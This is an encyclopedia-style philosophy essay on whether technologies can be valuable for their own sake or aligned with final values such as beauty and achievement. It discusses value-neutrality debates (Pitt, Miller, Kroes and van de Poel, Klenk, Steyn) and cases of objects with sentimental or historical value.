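# Whether technologies can be aligned with intrinsic values such as beauty and achievement

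## What it means to align a technology with an intrinsic value

People usually judge a technology by how well it serves some human purpose. A pump is good if it lifts water, and a translation program is good if it translates accurately. Philosophers have also asked whether technologies can serve goods that matter for their own sake, such as beauty, achievement and understanding. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) speak of "aligning" a system with human values, and in their terms the question is whether a technology can align with an intrinsic value. The question applies to pianos and spacecraft as much as to AI, and a bridge is probably the easiest example to understand.

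A bridge can be useful, beautiful and a feat of engineering, and any one of these merits can change without the others. Thousands of cars might cross a bridge over a wide estuary every day, while people drive out on Sundays to look at it and engineering students learn how its builders sank the piers in a current that had defeated two earlier attempts. If the city opens a tunnel and closes the road deck, the bridge carries no traffic but looks as good as before. If historians find that the piers stand on a natural shelf of rock and the work was easy, the bridge is less of a feat, but it is just as useful and beautiful. If the owner bolts advertising hoardings along both sides, the bridge is no longer beautiful, but cars still cross it and it is no less a feat of engineering.

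### Instrumental, final and strictly intrinsic value

The bridge's usefulness to drivers gives it *instrumental value*, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Most everyday praise of technology is of this kind. *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, a chapter in a volume on the moral status of technical artefacts, starts from ordinary remarks about tools, such as that a saw is good as a saw or a drill is poor as a drill. It then investigates whether an artefact (a physical object or program that people have made or modified on purpose) can also be good or bad in some way other than as a tool.

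*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, substantially revised 2025) introduces the idea through a chain of questions about why something is good. We can ask the same questions about the bridge. It is good that cars can cross because a nurse gets to the hospital on time, and that is good because her patients recover sooner and suffer less. If we keep asking why, at some point the only answer left is "it just is". Whatever we have reached at that point has final value, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it.

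To say that the bridge's beauty has final value is to say that its goodness does not derive from the goodness of something else, whereas the goodness of a clear road deck does. The beauty still depends on other features of the bridge, such as the sweep of the cables and the height of the towers. The same bridge can have both final value and value that derives from other goods.

In a stricter sense, *intrinsic value* is value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, such as its shape, and not on its history, its use or its relations to anything else. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test that fits this sense, which is to ask which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Alone in an otherwise empty universe, the bridge would keep its curve and its steel, but the feat would be gone, because a feat depends on who did the work and how hard it was.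 Whether the beauty would survive with nobody there to see it is disputed. A defender of the strict sense could reply by isolating the whole episode, including the builders and the current, instead of just the steel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for this reply, since it says that whether all final value rests on internal properties depends partly on what sort of thing has value.

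People who call beauty or achievement an intrinsic value in conversation usually mean that it matters for its own sake, not that it would have value in an otherwise empty universe. So in a question about what technologies can align with, "intrinsic values" means final values. The strict sense would exclude the bridge as a feat by definition. Christine Korsgaard distinguished the two contrasts (final against instrumental, intrinsic against extrinsic) in 1983, and the encyclopedia calls "final value" the more suitable term but keeps the older one for the sake of tradition.

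### Which goods are candidates

In 1973, the philosopher William Frankena published one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods. It includes life, health, pleasure, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The goods that matter most for technology all appear in some form: knowledge, understanding and wisdom, which Frankena groups together; "beauty, harmony, proportion in objects contemplated"; aesthetic experience, as a separate item; and "power and experiences of achievement". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), an early writer on AI alignment, reproduces the whole list as an inventory of what people value for its own sake and not only for its consequences.

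Frankena's list is ambiguous in places. Beauty "in objects contemplated" seems to be a property of an object, such as a bridge, that someone is looking at. "Experiences of achievement" could mean achieving something or merely feeling that one has, which are quite different if a machine did the work and the person only feels proud. The list identifies which goods to look for but leaves open whether a bridge, a program or only a person can have them.

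Some philosophers would deny that any of these items has intrinsic value. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only final good, so they value a beautiful bridge only as a means of pleasing people who look at it. Moore thought this view absurd because it implies that a world of pure pleasure, without knowledge, love, moral qualities or any enjoyment of beauty, is better than a world that has all of them and slightly less pleasure. His objection is more an appeal to judgement than a proof, and a hedonist can accept the implication. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic, because even if something had value in itself we could never know it, so such value could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia's answer, that something may have a property even if we cannot know whether it does, seems right. Still, for anyone who agrees with the hedonists or Beardsley, the question about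 technology and beauty becomes mostly a question about useful means.

We should also distinguish treating something as an end from its being one. *Values in Engineering and Technology* describes values internal to engineering practice, such as efficiency, reliability and enthusiasm for technology, which engineers pursue more or less independently of the product they are designing. An engineer may love efficiency for its own sake, but that does not by itself qualify it for Frankena's list of intrinsic values, because a more efficient way of doing something pointless is not obviously any better for being efficient.

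### Nyholm's four-way scheme

The literature on alignment already distinguishes between means and ends. Nyholm's introductory textbook *This is Technology Ethics* (2023) combines this distinction with the one between positive and negative value. Its fourth chapter has a section on each of the four combinations: instrumentally positive value alignment, instrumentally negative misalignment, positive non-instrumental value alignment, and negative non-instrumental value misalignment. Here "non-instrumental" means the same as "final".

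In his review, the philosopher Tobias Flattery lists the technologies that Nyholm's book discusses. Driverless cars illustrate instrumentally positive alignment. Nuclear missiles, data collection systems, car seats and soap dispensers illustrate instrumentally negative misalignment. Another example of the latter, from a passage quoted by Schmidt (2024) in *Book review*, is cars whose safety features are modelled on male drivers, which may leave women less protected in a crash. This misalignment is instrumental because the fault lies in the design's consequences. Robot and AI companions appear in both of the non-instrumental sections. Flattery mildly regrets that this breadth leaves little room for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, but he grants that value alignment is a concern for most or all technologies.

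Nyholm's journal article *A new control problem* (2022), published shortly before the book, fills in the same four combinations for a single good, control. He offers examples more than full arguments, and then asks the reader to assume that the resulting picture is roughly right. He observes that in most writing on AI safety, control has instrumentally positive value because losing it is dangerous. Control can also be instrumentally negative. In an example Nyholm borrows from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop, the car obeys at once, and a major crash follows.

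Nyholm's examples of control that is good in itself are self-control, which many philosophers count as part of virtue or personal autonomy, and virtuosity. People admire the gymnast Simone Biles for her command of her body and a violinist for command of the violin, and not just for what that command leads to. The opposite case is one person's control over another, with slavery as the extreme, which most people regard as bad in itself.

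Nyholm then applies these judgements to machines. If an AI system works as an extension of its user's agency, the user's control over it might count as a kind of self-control, and so might be good in itself. Complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being is bad, in Nyholm's view, because it symbolises the domination of a person, even if the robot has no humanlike mind and is not itself wronged. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have such minds. The owner of a humanoid robot therefore faces a dilemma, because control over it is instrumentally good, since giving it up would be unsafe, but non-instrumentally bad. Nyholm advises against building humanoid robots unless there is a very strong reason to do so.

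It is less clear how strong the symbolic argument is. Nyholm himself hedges it, allowing that complete control over a humanoid robot may be merely in poor taste. The example still shows that one technology can occupy several cells of the scheme at once, and that a verdict in one cell does not settle the others. The scheme leaves open where the final value is. When a violinist plays superbly, for example, it could be in the playing, in the player's mastery, or partly in the violin.

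### Serving, bearing and producing

A technology can relate to a good in at least three ways. It can *serve* the good by helping people reach it, *bear* the good by having it itself, or *produce* the good by bringing it about through its own operation. This division is a convenient way to keep different arguments apart. It does not come from Nyholm or the encyclopedia, and it leaves open whether any technology does bear or produce a final good.

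A microscope serves understanding. A biologist who watches a cell divide through it comes to grasp how tissue grows, and the understanding is hers, not the microscope's. A beautiful bridge bears beauty, if we take ordinary speech at face value, because the bridge itself is beautiful. A program that proves a theorem produces something. Once a mathematician has stated the theorem and started the program, it finds a proof that nobody had before without further help from her, whereas no understanding comes from a microscope unless somebody looks through it and thinks.

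The relations can overlap. A piano serves the pianist's performance, and it may also bear some beauty of its own as a piece of cabinet-making. If it is fitted with a mechanism that plays from a paper roll, it also produces music without a pianist. The theorem-proving program can serve understanding too, if mathematicians learn from its proof why the theorem holds. If the proof runs to a million lines that no one can follow, it may still establish that the theorem is true, but it is hard to say whose understanding it has improved.

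The distinction between these relations matters because an objection to one may not apply to the others. If machines understand nothing, then no program bears understanding, but the microscope still serves it. If nothing is beautiful unless someone can appreciate it, that would change what it means for the bridge to bear beauty, but it would not help us decide whether a program's proof is anyone's achievement. Someone who thinks technologies have value only as means can accept every example of serving while rejecting every example of bearing. The claim that technologies can align with beauty is therefore too vague to defend or attack until we specify which relation we mean.

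### Purposes and final goods

Much of the writing on AI alignment is about purposes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so turned his food and family to gold too. The purpose Midas stated differed from what he wanted on reflection. Closing that gap gives us *alignment with purposes*, in which a technology does what its users, its makers or society want it to do. This kind of alignment leaves open whether what they want is worth having.

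Writers on value alignment often don't distinguish values from goals, interests or preferences. In his chapter for Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024), Nyholm follows Russell and the philosopher Iason Gabriel in describing value alignment as a fit between AI systems and human "values, goals, or interests", as if it mattered little which. Often the difference doesn't matter. But Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that AI alignment strategies tend to treat people's preferences as concrete manifestations of their values, so that a machine aligned with preferences would count as aligned with values. Li adds that philosophers increasingly criticize this assumption.

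A technology can be aligned with people's purposes without being aligned with anything of final value, meaning anything good for its own sake. For example, an office might install a machine that files every incoming form in triplicate. Everyone there wants the third copy because there has always been one, and the machine makes it without fail. The third copies are kept in a cellar, where no one reads them. The machine does exactly what everyone wants, but the third copy contributes to nothing of final value. Someone might object that getting what one wants is itself good for its own sake, however pointless the want. On that view the machine does realise a little final value, and so does any technology that does as people wish. But the view also implies that the third copies are good for the people who wanted them in the same way as a friendship or a recovery from illness that they had wished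 for.

The opposite case is *alignment with a final value* that nobody set as a purpose. Suppose a railway company orders the cheapest viaduct that will carry its coal trains, under a contract with no requirements for appearance. The engineer repeats a single arch twenty times because one timber form costs less than several. Nobody was trying to make the viaduct beautiful, but it is, if bridges ever are. By Nyholm's description, which requires only fit, the viaduct is aligned with beauty. One could object that alignment implies aiming at something, and that this was luck. The objection has some practical force, because a company that gets beauty by accident has no particular reason to expect it from the next viaduct built to the same contract.

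## The view that technologies are valuable only as means

Many people hold that technologies have instrumental value and no final value, even when it seems otherwise. The railway company that ordered the coal viaduct sees it this way. The company paid for something to carry trains across a valley, and it thinks that when the mine closes, the viaduct will be worth whatever someone offers for the stone. Even some people who would travel a long way to look at the arches think this way about technology in general.

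The best case for this view starts from what artefacts are. A corkscrew, unlike a pebble, is for something, and someone who didn't know it was for pulling corks wouldn't know what a corkscrew was. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) describe a technical artefact as a physical object with a practical function, and add that neither the object nor the function is enough by itself. This is an old idea. Aristotle used houses and statues to explain his four causes, one of which, the final cause, is what a thing is for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Technology*). If pulling corks is what makes something a corkscrew, then how well it pulls them seems to be the only thing to judge it by.

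An artefact also seems to lose its value when it no longer serves a purpose. Steyn (2023), in *The Value of Technology Versus Nature*, describes a computer whose first owner dumps it and whose second owner uses it to hold a door open. It is now worthless as a computer but worth a little as a doorstop. Satellites that were once the best engineering of their day become junk that threatens newer satellites, although their titanium is unchanged. Steyn uses such cases to define technology and thinks that technology has final value, but the cases fit the view that it is valuable only as a means. If a satellite were valuable for its own sake, we would expect it to keep some of that value after its battery died.

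People do treasure things that no longer serve their original purpose. A museum keeps an ancient vase, and a daughter keeps her mother's wedding ring in a drawer. Someone who thinks that artefacts are only means can explain both cases. The vase helps visitors learn about the people who made it, and the ring keeps a memory vivid. In each case, what is good for its own sake is the end the object serves or the experience it causes, not the object itself. People who believe that only experiences have final value will always give this answer, but someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship have final value, and that artefacts do not, can give it too.

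The explanation can account for what people treasure without giving artefacts any final value. It doesn't show that artefacts have none, because the same method would work on almost anything. For example, we could explain why people treasure their friends by citing their help and pleasant company, but few people conclude that friends are only means.

Some philosophers go further and doubt that instrumental value is a kind of value at all. Kroes and van de Poel argue for this from the premise that if something is valuable, we have reasons to respond to it positively, for instance by protecting, admiring or using it. A sharp knife gives nobody a reason to cut anything. Wanting to cut something doesn't by itself give someone a reason to do so either, as is clear if he wants to cut his neighbour's tyres. When he does have a good reason to cut something, his reason to use the sharp knife comes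 from that reason, together with the general requirement to choose suitable means to one's ends. On this argument, to call it a good knife is to say only that it is fit for cutting. A technology with only instrumental value would then have no real value of its own, a stronger conclusion than most people who call technologies "mere means" probably intend.

### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Much of the published debate concerns a related claim, the *value-neutrality thesis*, that technologies contain no values and only their uses are good or bad. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Joseph Pitt. His *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) starts from the American gun lobby's slogan, quoted in the title. Pitt thinks the slogan offers a false choice, since people rarely kill with their bare hands, but he agrees that the people do the killing.

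Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. A bridge endorses nothing, so the definition comes close to settling the matter by itself. Pitt is aware of this and offers further arguments. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the main one from two premises:

1. If artefacts embody values in any non-trivial sense, we must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
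2. We cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.

It follows that artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second premise with a challenge based on a well-known story. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Robert Moses, a powerful New York planner, had made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. Winner said Moses did this to keep Black New Yorkers, many of whom had no car, away from the beaches. Pitt asks us to look at the blueprint of one of these overpasses and point to the racism. The blueprint gives the clearance beside a double-headed arrow, but that is only a distance. Another number gives the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why one number should be a human value and the other not. At the site he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much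 they weigh.

The question about weight is weak, since a debt has no weight either and people still have to pay it. The question about the two numbers is harder to answer, because anyone who says that the overpass embodies racism has to explain what singles out the clearance. Saying that Moses chose it for racist reasons describes Moses, not the overpass.

Winner's account of the overpasses may not be true. Joerges, and separately Woolgar and Cooper, disputed it in 1999. Kroes and van de Poel summarise doubts about whether Moses had racist reasons for the low clearance and whether it made the beaches impossible to reach by public transport. Both they and Miller accept Winner's version for the sake of argument, so the overpasses serve as a thought experiment in this debate.

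The argument Pitt says he defends most seriously is that even if technologies embody values, saying so is uninformative. He argues that every decision involves values, because anyone explaining a choice will appeal to one. When a company bids for a contract to build a device, its designers might argue for weeks about weight and cost, managers might revise the result, and production and marketing staff might make further decisions. If products embody values, this one embodies the values of all these people, and nobody could sort them out. Pitt makes a similar point about his university's football stadium, which might stand for prestige to the president and for a professional career to the players.

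Pitt also worries that people blame machines to escape responsibility. When a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, either the owner neglected the brakes or someone made or fitted them badly, so a person is at fault either way. Miller replies that treating technologies as neutral can also help people escape responsibility, as when arms manufacturers claim that they only supply neutral tools. Neither point is evidence for or against the thesis.

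### Miller's attack on both premises

Miller objects to the first premise, arguing that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. A blind person may love archery and collect mementos of great archers without being able to recognise excellence in the archer next to her. Some designs work better because people overlook the values in them. Bars between the seats of city benches stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never notice. As a pragmatist, Pitt could reply that a value nobody could ever detect would make no difference. The value in the benches is easy to detect once someone asks what the bars are for, so the example counts more against his second premise than his first.

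Miller also rejects Pitt's definition of a value. People can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics, and it is unclear what acting for the sake of mathematical beauty would mean for them. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a material object could embody a value.

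Miller argues against the second premise by describing several ways to find values in artefacts. The simplest is to read the design documents. The designers of one computer game for teaching girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity among their guiding values. Miller regards such documents as evidence of values in the game itself. Flaws can also be evidence of values. One video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Early colour film often rendered dark skin badly, and the standard card for calibrating the colours showed a white woman. Miller thinks such cases reveal tacit judgements about which customers mattered.

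One might object that all this is inference, whereas Pitt asked to be shown the value. Miller replies that observation in science also needs inference. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's report of the electron would be little more than a description of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. This is a good answer to Pitt's demand, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to explanation. The electron explains why the drops move, while the low clearance would stop buses whatever Moses had thought about the passengers.

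Miller then offers a sufficient condition for embodied value. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. One case that fits comes from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. The furnaces there had extra chambers to speed up the burning and no provision for keeping one person's ashes apart from another's, a design that would serve no purpose in an ordinary crematorium.

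The condition also gives a principled answer to Pitt's question about the two numbers on the blueprint. The depth of the roadbed has an ordinary engineering justification, while on Winner's account the clearance has none. But if Moses lowered the overpasses to save money, the condition no longer applies to them. Whether Miller's principle covers the most famous example in the debate therefore depends on whether the historical doubts that everyone sets aside are correct.

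Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values in artefacts last in a way that most human decisions don't. If Winner is right, the overpasses went on restricting bus passengers long after public opinion had turned against segregation. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system. These examples show that the effects of old decisions can be very hard to undo. It is less clear that they show the values themselves have lasted, since a rockfall can also block a road for a century without containing any values.

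### Safety in a sea dike

Kroes and van de Poel first ask which kind of value the neutrality thesis should be about. If it were about intrinsic value in the strict sense, it would be close to a truism, because an artefact's function depends on human intentions, which lie outside the object. Extrinsic final value is more promising, but some examples of it are irrelevant. A surviving car from the 1920s may be valuable for its own sake because it is rare, but nobody designed it to be rare. They therefore ask whether the properties that engineers design into an artefact can be the source of an extrinsic final value.

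Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to keep the sea off the land behind it, and the legal norms for dikes are norms of safety. They conclude that the dike's function is hardly distinguishable from the safety of the people who live there, which they take to be a final value. They contrast the dike with a knife. People may cut bread with a knife and stay healthy by eating the bread, but health isn't part of the knife's function. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, can help a museum protect its paintings, but that isn't the hygrometer's function.

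They then state that, in general, an artefact embodies a final value if its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and can do so because people designed it for that value. A pacemaker likely to kill its wearers would therefore not embody concern for life, however much its designers cared. An artefact can also embody a value without realising it. A speed bump on a racetrack tests the drivers' skill and makes nobody safer, but on this account it still embodies traffic safety, because its design would make an ordinary street safer.

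Kroes and van de Poel present this as a sufficient condition and leave open whether it is also necessary. The coal viaduct doesn't meet it, since nobody designed the viaduct for beauty. Neither does the Hewlett-Packard camera, unless somebody intended the camera to ignore Black faces.

Michael Klenk objects to accounts of this kind, which rest on an artefact's function and its designers' intentions. He argues that they make embodied values hard to know and leave no room for those values to change. On such accounts, someone who found an unfamiliar machine in a cellar, with no record of who built it or why, could not tell what values it embodied. Klenk proposes to explain embodiment by *affordances*, the actions that an artefact makes likelier in given circumstances. These depend on both the artefact's build and its surroundings. Klenk concludes that artefacts are not neutral, because we have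 reason to value some of their affordances. The bars on the city bench make sleeping there less likely whatever the designer had in mind. An observer could check this by watching the bench for a few nights, which answers Pitt more directly than a search through the archives would.

However, artefacts make many actions more likely. A kitchen knife makes it more likely that someone will cook dinner, but also that a quarrel will end in a stabbing. Klenk's account needs some way to decide which of these effects count and how strong they have to be. Natural things have similar effects. A shallow stretch of river makes people more likely to cross there, yet few would say that the river embodies a value. If the bench embodies a value and the river doesn't, the difference probably has to do with the fact that people designed the bench, which brings back the intentions that Klenk wanted to do without.

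### Whether a device for safety is more than a means

Steyn defends the neutrality thesis against all such examples. He argues that what looks like embodied value is just very high instrumental value. A microscope is a means to knowledge, a speed bump is a means to safety, and a death camp was a means to an evil end. He thinks we don't need to add in any of these cases that the value is in the object. He then imagines discovering that speed bumps damage suspensions and make cars more likely to malfunction, so that other measures protect people better. Speed bumps would then have no value for safety, which Steyn takes to show that nobody valued them for themselves.

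Steyn's example combines two situations. In the first, speed bumps make roads more dangerous. Kroes and van de Poel can agree that such bumps do not embody safety, because their condition for embodying a value requires a real capacity to contribute to it. In the second, speed bumps work but something else works better. This second situation is the more interesting test, and we can apply it to the dike.

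Suppose the government builds a storm barrier across the mouth of the bay. It protects the town better than the dike did, and the sea no longer reaches the dike. Kroes and van de Poel can say that the dike still embodies safety, since it would hold back the water if the water came. That seems true, but a spare key in a drawer also keeps its capacity to open the door, and we don't usually think of the key as good for its own sake. If the government now wants to remove the dike, the townspeople might object that they need a second line of defence, which is an instrumental reason. They might also object that their grandparents built the dike by hand. That could be a reason to value it for its own sake, but the reason would concern the dike's history rather than safety.

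The phrase "embodies a final value" seems to cause the trouble, because it could mean two things. It could mean that the dike is valuable for its own sake, or that the dike contributes by design to something else that is. Their condition requires only the second. But a dike that contributes to a final value is a means to it, and designing the dike to contribute doesn't make it an end. It isn't even obvious that safety from flooding is a final value. The natural explanation of why safety is good is that without it people might drown or lose their homes, which suggests that safety too is a means.

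Steyn's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the dike is good for its own sake. (He speaks of "intrinsic" value where Kroes and van de Poel say "extrinsic final", but this makes little difference here.) It doesn't show that the word "embodied" is useless. Engineers who want to design for moral values need to describe how a dike built to meet a safety standard differs from a natural sandbank that happens to protect a town just as well, and they can do so without claiming that dikes are ends in themselves.

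### AI models that choose between options

None of the technologies in these examples makes choices. On Pitt's account, values rank states of affairs and guide choices between them, so he can deny that a razor or an overpass has values. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use this account to argue against him. An artificial agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals in some environment without step-by-step supervision, does choose between options. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that to choose, it must rank the options, and that it can rank them by moral values such as honesty or fairness.

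Swoboda and Lauwaert give the example of a program that trades on financial markets. It could make money by "spoofing", which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they go through. A program could also contain a model that ranks such deception below honest trades. Swoboda and Lauwaert examine two ways of giving agents a model of morality, which they call artificial conscience and ethical prompting. They report that in text-based games, agents with such models behaved more ethically than agents without them.

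Pitt could reply that a machine can rank things without endorsing the standards it uses. A machine that rejects undersized eggs ranks eggs by size, but the standards are the farmer's. In the same way, the program's preference for honest trades might just be its designers' preference in numerical form, much like the clearance on the blueprint. But Pitt also holds that every choice involves values, so he would have to say that the program doesn't really choose, and give an account of choosing that explains why not.

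Swoboda and Lauwaert may not need the point about choice to reject the neutrality thesis. They interpret the thesis as the claim that an artefact's design gives us no reason to expect its effects to align with a value. On that reading, the sea dike refutes the thesis, since its design gives us strong reason to expect that the people behind it will be safer. Swoboda and Lauwaert present decision-making as an addition to the older reasons for rejecting neutrality.

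### What the neutrality debate leaves open

Swoboda and Lauwaert set aside beauty and truth and discuss only moral values. Still, if their argument works for honesty, it seems to work for beauty too. An agent that ranked bridge designs by how they look would then embody beauty as a value, though its own code might be ugly and its owners might delete it without regret when a better one came along. The agent, the honest trading program and the dike behind the storm barrier may all embody a value in some useful sense without being valuable for their own sake.

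Something can also have value without containing any values. A value in Pitt's sense is someone's endorsement, and a canyon contains nobody's endorsement of anything, yet many people think that canyons are good for their own sake. The same could be true of an artefact. Steyn, for example, denies that speed bumps and guns contain values but argues that it is good in itself for there to be technology. Pitt's blueprint argument does not refute that position, because an overpass may have value even if it contains no values. People who think that technologies are valuable only as means therefore have to rely on the argument from function, and on their explanations of why people keep old vases and wedding rings.

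## The view that an artefact can be valuable for its own sake

The argument from function assumes that if a thing has a purpose, and nobody would want it otherwise, then all its value comes from that purpose. Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) gives a reason to doubt this by distinguishing final from instrumental value, and intrinsic from extrinsic value. If we keep the two distinctions separate, we can accept that a frying pan gets its goodness from stoves and hungry people, and so has no goodness in itself, without concluding that nobody could sensibly value it for its own sake.

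Korsgaard's examples are finely made useful things, such as handsome china, enamelled frying pans and, most famously, a mink coat. People who want a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka were warmer. They might list the coat among the things they have always wanted, next to adventure, travel and peace of mind. Yet Korsgaard also calls a coat "essentially instrumental", because people who didn't feel the cold would never think about coats. She concludes that people may value such things partly for their own sakes, provided the things are useful.

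If an object's final value can depend on its usefulness, the object can lose that value when it breaks, so the dead satellite is no longer evidence that technologies are only means. A cook who loves an enamelled pan for its colour and its weight in the hand may stop caring about it when the base cracks, but this doesn't show that she valued it only as a means of cooking.

The comparison with the parka is weaker evidence than it seems, because people might refuse the parka for reasons that still make the mink coat a means to something other than warmth. They might prefer mink because it is softer or because it shows that they are rich. The pan is a slightly better example, since a cook who lives alone impresses nobody with it, but she may still want it for the pleasure of looking at it.

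Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept Korsgaard's conclusion but find a flaw in her main argument for it. When she says that the source of a thing's value can lie outside it, she could mean either the features people value it for or whatever makes those features count. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but their positions matter only because of human conventions. Similarly, a cook's desires might give a pan its value, but if she desires it for its colour and weight, which are internal properties, its value would still be intrinsic in the strict sense. To find final value that is not strictly intrinsic, we need cases where people value a thing for its relations to other things. The mink coat may still be one, because its usefulness is a relation to people who feel the cold, but there are clearer cases.

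### Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998), Shelly Kagan discusses the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared slaves in the rebel states free. The pen was a means to a great good, but nobody needs it to sign anything now. Kagan suggests that because of its history we could reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world is "richer for the existence of the pen". He thinks it would probably have no final value without that history. Unlike Korsgaard's frying pan, Kagan's pen can therefore have final value after it has stopped being useful.

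Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add Napoleon's hat, a gun that soldiers used at Verdun, and a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. They consider the objection that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to someone they admire. They reply that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without being the purpose for which they value it. They compare the dress to a wilderness, which people can value even if they can never visit it. Similarly, if the dress were in a vault that nobody would ever open again, an admirer who heard that the vault had burned down would probably still mind. That is some evidence that she valued the dress as more than a means, although a critic could say that the news has only spoiled a comforting thought.

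Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that none of these objects can have final value, even on the definitions that defenders of such cases accept. On one of those definitions, a thing lacks final value if it has its value because something else has value. On Kagan's account, the pen has final value because it was instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because the emancipation it helped bring about was good. The definition therefore rules out the pen. It also rules out the dress, whose value would be different if Diana had been a villain. Tucker makes parallel arguments using definitions based on what it is fitting to care about and on what directly adds value to the world.

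The argument is valid, but the definition may be too strict. If a lifeguard swims out in a storm to save a child and fails, we can admire her courage for its own sake, since it led to nothing. But if she had swum out to save a hat, we would think her foolish. The value of her courage depends on the value of the child's life, even though we don't admire the courage as a means to anything. If courage can have final value that depends on the value of something else, the pen might too. Tucker could reply that the final value belongs to the whole episode, including the child, rather than to the courage alone.

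Tucker explains the value of these objects as sentimental. They can stir people's feelings, which makes them valuable *for* those people but not good from an impartial point of view. Lincoln's pen looks like an exception only because so many people feel strongly about Lincoln. Fletcher (2009) also discusses sentimental value, but treats it as one of the types of value that Korsgaard's distinction allows for. Levi Tenen, quoted in Philosophy News, says that "warranted love or admiration for the related person" can give someone a reason to value an object for its own sake. On this view, my admiration for Lincoln can give me a reason to care about the pen itself, and because the admiration must be warranted, the reason doesn't rest on my feelings alone.

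None of these cases depends on the object being a piece of technology. If Lincoln had always touched a particular stone before he signed anything, the stone would have the same claim to final value as the pen. So even if the pen and the dress have final value, they support only the conclusion that some artefacts are good for their own sake because of whose they were or what people did with them.

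### Whether the value belongs to the object

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves set out the main objection to the view that objects can be valuable for their own sake, which is that the value belongs to a state of affairs rather than to the object. Having belonged to Diana is a relation between the dress and something outside it, but Diana is part of the fact that *Diana's dress exists*. If that fact is what has value, its value depends only on what is internal to it, as Moore would have expected, and the dress itself is not good for its own sake.

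The objection that only states of affairs have final value is attractive for two reasons. First, if it is true, we can hope to work out the value of a whole from the values of its parts, which is harder if we have to add the values of objects, such as hats, to the values of facts. Second, many philosophers think that to be valuable is to be worth preferring, and preferences seem to be for states of affairs. For example, a person who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple.

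Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable, so the objection gets the explanation backwards. This won't persuade someone who thinks the dress is valuable because it is good that it exists. Their stronger reply is that it is hard to say which fact has the value. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that we have it. Perhaps no such fact is good, and it would only be bad if somebody destroyed the dress on purpose. They even doubt that people who treasure the dress think its existence makes the world better, although Kagan does think this about the pen.

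Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's strongest reply is that valuing isn't always preferring. When we protect a wilderness or cherish a dress, the object of our attitude is the wilderness or the dress itself. They doubt that cherishing or love can be completely translated into wanting certain facts to hold, as a critic might propose, for instance that the dress stays dry and free of moths. This seems right, since a careful warehouse manager may want all the same facts to hold without cherishing anything. They later considered, in *Tropic of value*, whether the value might instead belong to "tropes", which are particular instances of properties, such as this dress's having been Diana's.

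The dispute has practical consequences. A curator who thinks a particular steam engine is valuable for its own sake will oil it and keep the rain off, but she needn't want a second one. If the good thing is that working steam engines exist, it seems we should build more. The curator's attitude to the engine also differs from her attitude to people. A blog post on Korsgaard's distinctions, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), separates whether an object has final value from whether our reasons exist on the object's behalf. She can therefore keep the engine dry for its own sake without thinking that this benefits the engine.

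### Steyn's definition of technology

Steyn places the value in states of affairs. He thinks that it is good in itself for the world to contain technology, and that little if any analytic philosophy has defended this view. His thesis starts by defining a technology as an intentional, functional artefact, where an artefact is any physical object that people have made or modified, even by accident. Plastic microbeads in the sea are artefacts but not technologies, because nobody meant them to be there and they do nothing useful. A heart has a function, but nobody made it. The first dish of penicillin worked but was an accident, whereas today's penicillin meets all three conditions.

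Steyn uses "functional" to mean that a thing does what it is supposed to do, so a broken microwave in a junkyard is no longer technology. He admits that this is a choice of words, made to have a simple name for the things he will call valuable, and he points out that some definitions of art likewise require artworks to have aesthetic merit. The choice is harmless as long as we remember that "technology is good in itself" then applies only to things that work, and not to everything that engineers make.

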